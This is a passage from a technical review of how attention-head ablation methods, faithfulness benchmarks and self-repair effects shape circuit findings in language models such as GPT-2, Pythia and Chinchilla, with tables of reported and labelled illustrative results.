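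The direction of the test has a similar effect. If a researcher runs a clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, the clean signal has to pass through the circuit. If the researcher instead runs a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's heads, their clean outputs can also reach the answer through edges outside the circuit. A circuit could therefore pass the second test and fail the first, even though both compare the result with the full model's output.

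Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the method used to measure it as well as on the circuit, and that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For example, a mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the dataset used to compute the average, so a circuit tested this way does not have to account for anything that stays constant, such as the grammar of the sentence template.

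### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which applies the same faithfulness test to every method. Researchers submit either a score for every component or a series of circuits of different sizes. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the curve. A method that needs 2% of the edges to reproduce the behaviour therefore scores higher than one that needs 20%, and researchers don't have to justify a particular threshold. They can develop methods on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a private one.

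This makes methods comparable, but Miller and colleagues' objection still applies because the scores depend on the benchmark's choice of ablation. The scores also don't measure precision. A backup head that adds little while the main heads are working will probably add little to the curve, so finding it would barely improve a ranking's score.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well in a 2025 competition on the benchmark. One combined several methods into an ensemble, which *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explored. The other filtered out components whose contributions to the behaviour were unstable. An ordinary threshold on average scores has no such filter, so it can keep a component with a high average score even if its effects are erratic.

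### Held-out effects and matched random heads

A researcher studying a new behaviour usually has no reference circuit, but can still use controls. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on a network with shuffled weights, which should contain no circuit for the task. All three methods did better on the trained network. But with zero ablation, the other two could also improve their scores on the shuffled network, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

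Huang tested the five heads selected on the copying task (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) against controls. One control drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Another replaced each selected head with a different head from the same layer. Matching by layer matters because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the model.

| Heads | Mean effect on fresh examples, in nats | Middle 90% of the random sets |
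|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | |
| Random five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random five from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 1,000 random sets in either control did as well as the selected heads. Huang calculated the p-value as (k + 1)/(1,000 + 1), where k is the number of random sets that did at least as well, so p was 0.001, the lowest value the test can give.

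The ranking of heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data, so the heads with the largest effects in one half were almost certain to beat random heads in the other. That result rules out a lucky selection, but it doesn't show that the heads have anything to do with copying in particular.

Huang therefore repeated the ablations on simple addition problems and subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. A head that matters only for copying should keep nearly all of its score.

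| Model and sample | Selected heads: copying minus addition | p against random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 examples per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 examples per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 examples per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

In the first run, the difference of 0.139 implies that removing one of the five heads hurt addition by an average of about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as it hurt copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets looked at least as specific. In the larger run, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the number rose to about 273. The five heads matter, but the GPT-2 small results give no solid evidence that they matter especially for copying. The selected heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller six-layer version of GPT-2, passed the test.

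Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current word and attend to the word that came after it, which is what this task requires. Yet none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit made Huang's top five. This may be because several induction heads do the same work, so removing one has little effect, but Huang did not test this. A matched control can expose heads that don't belong in a selection, but it can't identify heads that a one-at-a-time score has missed.

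### Faulty hooks and saturated accuracy

Controls of this kind also assume that the ablation works as intended. The faulty program that Huang found applied its hook (the code that changes a layer's numbers while the model runs) too late, after the output matrix had mixed the heads. The faulty and correct scores differed by an average of 0.067 nats across all heads, more than twice the mean effect of a random head. The mistake was just as damaging in DistilGPT2, where the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.001 and again had none of their top five heads in common.

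Fresh examples might not expose such an error, since removing the wrong numbers can have a repeatable effect. Huang instead used tests that don't involve the task to check that the hook zeroes the requested head's numbers and no others, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

Measuring only accuracy can also hide effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, with an average log-probability of −0.83 nats for the correct word, or a probability of about 0.44. A loss of 0.412 nats would lower that probability to about 0.29, but the correct word could easily remain the model's first choice, leaving accuracy unchanged.

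Accuracy on addition was already zero and could not fall further. Using it as the measure would have hidden any damage to addition and made every head that lowered accuracy on copying look specific to copying. Log-probability avoided this because it could still fall from its average of −7.44 nats on addition.

### Comparing the top heads of two models

Another possible check is whether the same heads have the largest effects at two checkpoints (saved versions) of a model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ablated each of 1,024 heads at two checkpoints on nine tasks that involved predicting the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared the ten heads with the largest effects at each checkpoint using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number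 on at least one.

The average Jaccard index across the nine tasks was 0.00585 with both mean ablation and activation patching. Two lists of ten heads that share one head have an index of 1/19, or 0.053, so this average corresponds to one shared head in one task. Chance would produce about 0.9 shared heads across the nine tasks.

Sheng and Fu's two checkpoints came from separate training runs, one with all the model's weights free and the other with 75% of them held at zero. Head numbers are mostly arbitrary labels, since swapping two heads within a layer, weights included, leaves the model's output unchanged. There was therefore little reason to expect head 12 in one model to do the same job as head 12 in the other. The result is a good reason not to use one model's list of heads as the reference for another, but it doesn't show whether the ranking by ablation effect within either model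 is reliable.

Sheng and Fu also selected heads by counting certain connections in the circuits they had extracted. The selections from the two models seemed to agree well, with a Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had the same count, and the program broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. A top-ten rule can therefore create agreement that the scores don't support.

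They then checked the heads selected by connection count against the ablation effects within each model. Of the 90 selections, ten for each task, 31 in the unrestricted model and 46 in the sparse one were among the 100 heads with the largest effects. Random selection would give about nine. The connection counts therefore carry some information, but the selected heads were concentrated in particular layers, so comparing them with random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter test.

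## Self-repair measured across whole models

The backup heads were found in one small model, using one kind of sentence. Two later studies looked for self-repair more widely, the first in a larger model's recall of facts and the second in ordinary text across several model families. Both found it, but the amount varied too much for a single correction to fit all ablation scores.

### The Hydra effect

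McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each stopped just before a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured in two ways how much each attention layer and MLP layer mattered to the model's top prediction.

The two measures were a layer's direct effect and its ablation effect. The ablation effect was the average result of replacing the layer's output at the last token with its output on each of 15 other prompts.

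They expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and should harm any later layers that use its output. But for most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would give a different order than ranking them by the other.

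To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the Greek monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Many of the later MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top prediction, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These layers lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that prediction was ablated.

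The total compensation for ablating layer k is the sum of these changes:

Compensation(k) = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

where the sum runs over all the attention and MLP layers after the ablated one. For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line across the 1,209 prompts, predicting the compensation from the layer's direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.96. The slope gives the share of the loss that later layers restore. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

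The relationship was weak at both ends of the model. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, although ablating them does a lot of damage, and the last layers have few later layers to compensate for them. Other attention layers supplied much of the repair when the ablated layer was early, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers erasing less.

Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the cause of its self-repair. But removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, which might explain the erratic results. Rushing and Nanda expected that ablating single heads might give cleaner results.

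### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated every head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B, in some cases with fewer tokens. For each token, they recorded the head's direct effect on the correct next token, replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the token's logit again. Written with signed changes, their self-repair formula is

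Self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. The replacement comes from unrelated text and so contributes roughly nothing to the correct token, which makes ΔDE about −0.5 for a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, as before.

If the head was lowering the correct token's logit, a negative result reflects compensation, which counters the rise that removing the head should cause. If the head was raising the logit, a negative result means the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution, because later components depended on the head's output and did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and set it aside. The formula gives only the net result, so breakage can hide some repair in the same head.

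Averaged over the million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B had smaller ablation effects than direct effects. Some of these heads were in the last layer, which is odd because nothing after them could respond. (In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run side by side, so only the final LayerNorm comes after the last layer's heads.)

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all the text mostly covers tokens where the head does almost nothing. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged over only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest, or 20,000 out of a million. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, though the amount differed between heads, even within a layer. The filter makes self-repair easier to see, but we can infer little about typical text from averages over the tokens where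 each head is most useful.

### Different amounts of repair for the same head

Rushing and Nanda also plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Head 20.14 had large direct effects on some tokens, but these effects were not clearly related to the change in the logit, which may mean that the model repairs this head almost completely.

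On some tokens, the repair was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 has a self-repair of 0.7, removing it raises the logit by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda picked the four heads by hand, so the plots don't show how common this is. They do disprove simple rules such as "late heads always recover 70%", and they show that self-repair is no more regular for single heads than for whole layers.

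Most researchers average a head's score over many prompts before applying a threshold. A head whose removal lowers the logit by 0.4 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.4 on the other half has an average score of zero, so a threshold on the average can't distinguish it from a head that does nothing.

### Repair by the final LayerNorm

The repair in Pythia's last layer has to come from the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Researchers normally calculate direct effects with S held fixed, but S changes in a real ablation.

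Let r be the final residual stream and w the direction for the correct token, so that the logit is w · r / S. (This leaves out a constant that doesn't change.) Ablating a last-layer head changes r by some vector Δh and changes S to S′. The new logit is (w · r + w · Δh) / S′. Since w · r equals S times the old logit, and w · Δh equals S times ΔDE, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

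The second term is the head's lost contribution, slightly rescaled. The first term comes from everything else in the residual stream. If S′ is smaller than S, LayerNorm amplifies the other components' contributions.

Even a small change in S can matter because the whole logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it. For a token with a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. LayerNorm offsets 38% of the head's direct effect without any other component changing its output.

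S tends to fall because components often write in similar directions. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream, and a replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had its highest direct effect. S fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping to raise it.

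"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates how much of each head's direct effect LayerNorm restores when the head is ablated. It takes the head's total self-repair and subtracts the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers. It then divides the remainder by the head's direct effect on each token, limits the result to between 0 and 100%, and averages the results across tokens. The average is around 30% in many layers.

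That figure is rough for two reasons. It is a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair. It also depends heavily on the cap. If LayerNorm restored twice the loss on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest, the average would be 30% with the cap and 60% without it. The actual averages without the cap were too extreme to interpret. Rushing and Nanda treat the number mainly as evidence that the mechanism exists.

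Later studies found a smaller role for LayerNorm. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of this, and copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 by subtracting less, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalization. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the response it examined in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to rescaling.

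These results don't necessarily conflict with the 30% figure. Both later studies measured the gap between competing answers, and rescaling changes that gap only in proportion to its size. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and the wrong one 6, a 2% change in S adds 0.20 to the right answer but only 0.08 to the gap. The 2% filter also favours LayerNorm, because when one head strongly predicts a token, other components often do too.

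Whether rescaling counts as self-repair depends on the definition of direct effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, calculated the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small twice, once with S fixed and once with S recalculated after subtracting the head's output. The two results differed on average by 49% of the typical effect. The difference disappeared when they fine-tuned a version of the model to work with a constant in place of S. Direct effect with S fixed is therefore an approximation, and some of the apparent self-repair is error in that approximation.

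### Anti-erasure neurons

The second mechanism is the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in MLP layers. Suppose an early head has a direct effect of 1.0 on the correct logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and copy suppression is the same process in an attention head.

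In this example, the ablation effect better measures the head's contribution. The intact model gains only 0.3 from the head, since the neuron always cancels the rest of its effect. A low ablation effect would be more misleading for a head with a backup, because that head may perform the whole task until someone removes it. The self-repair formula cannot distinguish these two cases.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible for self-repair by ablating head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which sits just before the last MLP layer. For each of the tokens where that layer repaired the most, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit on the same tokens, so a layer-level score would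 have hidden the erasing neuron.

A few neurons can do a lot of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but when Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8, the top repairing neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly. These small changes mostly cancel, but their total absolute size is considerable. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was lowering the correct logit on average before the ablation.

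The neurons responsible also change with the text. Of the 2% of tokens where the model repaired head 10.11 most, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16%. A researcher therefore couldn't remove this kind of self-repair by freezing a short, fixed list of neurons.

### Does repair change which heads pass a threshold?

Rushing and Nanda argue that thresholds can still work despite a lot of self-repair. Someone looking for a circuit only needs to know whether each component belongs in it, not the exact size of its effect. Importance is also heavy-tailed, with a few components having very large effects and most having tiny ones. Even if self-repair hides most of an important head's effect, the head should still score far above the unimportant ones.

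They also concede that this argument has limits. Repair can be complete or excessive, especially on narrow sets of prompts. If the amount of repair differs greatly between components, a threshold may wrongly include or exclude those near it.

The following invented list shows how both points can be true. The heads that belong in the circuit are A, B, C and D, the only ones with a direct effect at or above the threshold of 0.20.

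| Head | Direct effect | Share repaired | Ablation effect | Kept at 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 70% | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 1.50 | 60% | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 0.40 | 75% | 0.10 | No |
| D | 0.30 | 20% | 0.24 | Yes |
| E | 0.15 | 0% | 0.15 | No |
| F | 0.02 | 0% | 0.02 | No |

Heads A and B lose well over half of their measured effect and still pass the threshold easily, as the heavy-tail argument predicts. Head C fails although its direct effect is larger than D's. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 includes C but also E, which doesn't belong. No threshold on the ablation effects selects exactly A, B, C and D, because E now ranks above C.

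The problem arises because the model repairs some heads' effects more than others. If it repaired 70% of every head's effect, the heads would stay in the same order, and a threshold of 0.06 would select the right four.

More generally, if the model repairs a share s of a head with direct effect d, the ablation effect is (1 − s)d, ignoring anything the head does through later components. The head passes a threshold T only if

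d ≥ T / (1 − s)

For a head to be kept, its direct effect has to be at least 3.3 times the threshold at 70% repair and ten times the threshold at 90%. At 100% repair, the head falls below any positive threshold, however large its direct effect.

The heavy-tail argument works if the important heads are far enough above the threshold for the amount of repair they receive. In the IOI circuit they often aren't. Gong and colleagues' figures for the three name movers (an average direct effect of 0.84 and an average ablation effect of 0.10) imply that the model repairs about 88% of the loss when one of them is ablated. A head would need a direct effect of about 1.7 to pass a threshold of 0.20 after that much repair. These heads rank near the top by direct effect, so the problem isn't limited to borderline heads.

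Gupta and colleagues found that the amount of repair can also depend on model size. They tested six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, on 2,000 IOI sentences. In each model, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how far the logit difference fell. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
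|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, performance improved slightly after the ablation, so any positive threshold would reject the ablated heads as a group. The same threshold could easily keep the heads ablated in the three largest models, although they had contributed about as much. Gupta and colleagues removed several heads at once, so the table doesn't give the repair for any single head. It does show that Rushing and Nanda were right to worry about narrow sets of prompts, where overcompensation can be the average result, not just an occasional one.

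Part of the difference comes from copy suppression. In Pythia-410M, the two copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the right answer's lead, so they can restore much of it by subtracting less when the retrieving heads are removed. In Pythia-12B, copy suppression subtracts only about 0.2. The largest model still has useful backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held them at their normal outputs, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. They suggest that other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel some of the backup, but they haven't tested this.

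Researchers still use fixed cut-offs despite knowing about self-repair. *HydraHead* (2026), which selects heads for a more efficient model design, counts a head as critical if patching it changes the score by at least 0.01 in either direction. It acknowledges that backup heads make these changes too small. Counting changes in either direction helps with overcompensation, since a head can pass when removing it improves the score. But the method first patches whole layers and examines heads only in the layers that pass. McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation for whole layers too, so this first step could discard a layer that contains important heads.

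The argument's other weak point is that it assumes a heavy tail, which some behaviours may not have. In Gao and Gao's ablations of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, no head had a large effect on its own. In such cases, even modest differences in repair could reorder the list.

### Iterative inference

These results don't explain why a model can repair itself when its heads are never ablated in normal use. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose. The LayerNorm result made them more cautious, because that repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Ablation can also put a model into internal states that no real text would produce, and some apparent self-repair may just be an odd reaction to those states.

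Self-repair can also occur when heads are damaged rather than removed. Gupta and colleagues damaged ten heads in Pythia-410M by storing their weights at very low precision with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain self-repair with the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers repeatedly improve a running prediction of the next token, instead of each carrying out a separate step in a long procedure. Several heads may then be able to do the same job. The first head to do it also produces a signal that suppresses the later ones. If a researcher removes the first head, the signal disappears and a later head does the job.

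The IOI heads fit this description fairly well. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start doing so in IOI sentences if they receive the residual stream as it was before the name movers wrote to it. Rushing and Nanda found other heads that respond to their own output. The more of head 21.1's output they added back into its input in GPT-2 medium, the more its direct effect shrank.

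But some heads write more strongly when they receive their own output, which a "job done" signal doesn't explain. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain circuits in which later parts depend on earlier ones. In the IOI task, for example, the S-inhibition heads have to act before the name movers can copy the right name.

Self-repair is weak evidence for the iterative inference hypothesis. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair as support, but Rushing and Nanda proposed the hypothesis partly to explain self-repair. Anti-erasure and LayerNorm would produce some repair even if the hypothesis were false.

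Evidence from unablated models avoids this circularity. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. The strength of this correction also changed when they altered the previous layer's output. This fits the idea that layers continually revise a guess, and it means that ablating the earlier layer would produce anti-erasure. But it can't be the general cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 was one of the two families that didn't show the pattern.

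Rushing and Nanda's other counterexample was that models didn't seem to repair previous-token heads or induction heads, perhaps because these do basic work. They described this as an anecdotal impression, and newer results make it doubtful for induction heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed up to 63.7% of the ability to continue a repeated sequence, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The small losses could mean that other heads compensated, or that many heads were already doing the same work before the ablation.

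## How the replacement value changes a head's score

In May 2026 an independent researcher described a small experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the residual stream into thousands of features, each responding to a narrow pattern. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find the attention head that drove it, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time and recorded how the feature's activation changed.

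| Head | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero ablation pointed clearly to head 3 as the feature's driver, but under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly raised the activation. The largest change under mean ablation was also a rise, and it came from removing head 2, which zero ablation had scored at about zero. A threshold of a 20% drop would keep one head under zero ablation and none under mean ablation. The two methods sometimes agree. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% with either method.

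The formulas in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) split a head's output into its average over some reference data and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two methods can give the same head different scores. For example, if a head adds about 2 to the logit difference on every prompt, zero ablation gives it a score of about 2 and mean ablation a score of about 0. A threshold of 0.5 would then keep the head under zero ablation and drop it under mean ablation. Both scores are valid, but zero ablation measures whether the model needs the head's output at all, while mean ablation measures whether it needs what the head computes from the current prompt.

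*Thinking Sparks!* compared heads linked to reasoning with heads from the base model. In preliminary tests, mean-ablating either set lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. Because this barely separated the two sets, the main analysis used zero ablation. Choosing an ablation for this reason is risky, since part of the separation may be a reaction to the unnatural value of zero. The paper therefore treats its large effects only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by complete removal.

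The choice of replacement value also affects how well a ranking of heads matches the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablations, their measure of ranking quality was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled outputs and 0.753 with means. The choice can also determine whether a study finds an effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed slightly better suited to the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

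### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to settle which replacement value to use by asking how well the model could perform without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing adds misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives later components conflicting signals. If a researcher replaces a name mover's output with its output on a sentence about Anna, the model loses its evidence for "Mary" and also gains some for "Anna". Only the loss of evidence for "Mary" reflects the head's importance.

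Their solution is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(model with c set to a, full model)

where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any one of them. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much harm as a*, so their average does too.

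Li and Janson scored GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers on the IOI task with several methods. The middle column below is calculated from the median ratios they report. The last column compares each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Typical score, relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
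|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, a threshold of 0.09 under zero ablation is about as strict as 0.01 under optimal ablation. Researchers can't simply rescale the threshold when they change methods, because the ratio varies enough between components to change their order. The rank correlations show that the order changes most under zero ablation.

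Li and Janson also have evidence for optimal ablation from whole circuits, which helps because agreement with counterfactual ablation doesn't prove the method right. Under the other ablations they tried, their search found IOI circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one and 84% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one. If the hand-built circuit is roughly correct, its extra loss under the other methods must come mainly from spoofing by the ablated components. This inference is reasonable, although it relies on a circuit with known gaps.

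Optimal ablation does not solve the problem of self-repair and could make it worse. It measures the best performance the model can reach without a component, so anything the rest of the model can do instead lowers that component's score. For a head with backups, the optimal constant may be the one that lets the backups compensate most, which would give the head a low score. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, since so much redundancy would be wasteful, but GPT-2 small has backup heads on a fairly simple task.

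This approach also has smaller drawbacks. KL divergence is never negative, so the score can't distinguish a head that helps from one that hurts. Some components may always carry such specific information that no constant is neutral. The constants also have to be trained for each component and task. *MIB* starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu use the ordinary ablations but measure where each replacement value falls between two prompts. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and they kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly.

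They worked with units smaller than heads, such as single neurons. Let a be a unit's activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Clamping the unit to a value v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its normal value and its partner's value, which favours neither answer. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, as in activation patching, and doses below −1 push it past the partner's value.

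The same clamp can give very different doses, as in these two invented pairs:

| | a | a′ | m | Δ | Dose when clamped to 2 | Dose when clamped to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Pair 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | −1 | −3 | −7 |

If the unit's mean activation is 2, mean ablation removes exactly the signal that separates the prompts in pair 1. On one prompt of pair 2, it pushes the unit far past its value for the opposite answer. On the other prompt, where the unit's normal value is 3, the same clamp gives a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal that ablation should remove.

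Each standard method therefore gives a dose that the researcher didn't choose. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation is neutral on average when the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but individual pairs received doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation from the same balanced data is about equally likely to draw a replacement from a prompt with the same answer, which changes little, or from one with the opposite answer, which reverses the signal.

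Attention heads have the same problem. For two of the IOI name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, mean ablation gave a median dose of almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of sentence pairs for 9.6 and on only 8% for 9.9. Ranking these two heads by mean ablation therefore means comparing the results of rather different interventions.

### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then looked at how later units respond to the dose. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set the core to a chosen dose and measured the contribution of each later unit, r, by giving it the value it would have on the partner prompt and recording how far the right answer's lead fell. Their law for this contribution is a straight line:

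E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ_r is how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core's signal. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and so contributes less when the signal weakens. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a counterweight with own_r = −1.79 and γ_r = −1.16. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the line gives a contribution of −2.95, so the neuron works against the right answer. With the core neutral, the contribution is −1.79. A before-and-after comparison would count the increase of 1.16 as self-repair, even though the neuron still works against the right answer.

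Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. At these new doses, the lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance.

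This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is linear, because the new doses lay between the old ones and a curve fitted to the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. A unit that stayed inactive until the core's signal fell below some level, and then switched on, should have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise, which the measurements don't show.

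The weights provide a second line of evidence. Units whose input weights more closely matched the direction in which the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match did not predict the slope's sign. It also correlated about as strongly with the unit's contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to the slope.

### The same test on the IOI heads

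As an independent test, Ahmad and colleagues set the dose of name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small and examined ten heads in the next two layers. Seven of the ten fit the law, and all seven were counterweights.

| Head | Group | Slope | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup (not among the published 26) | −0.058 | Yes |
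| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

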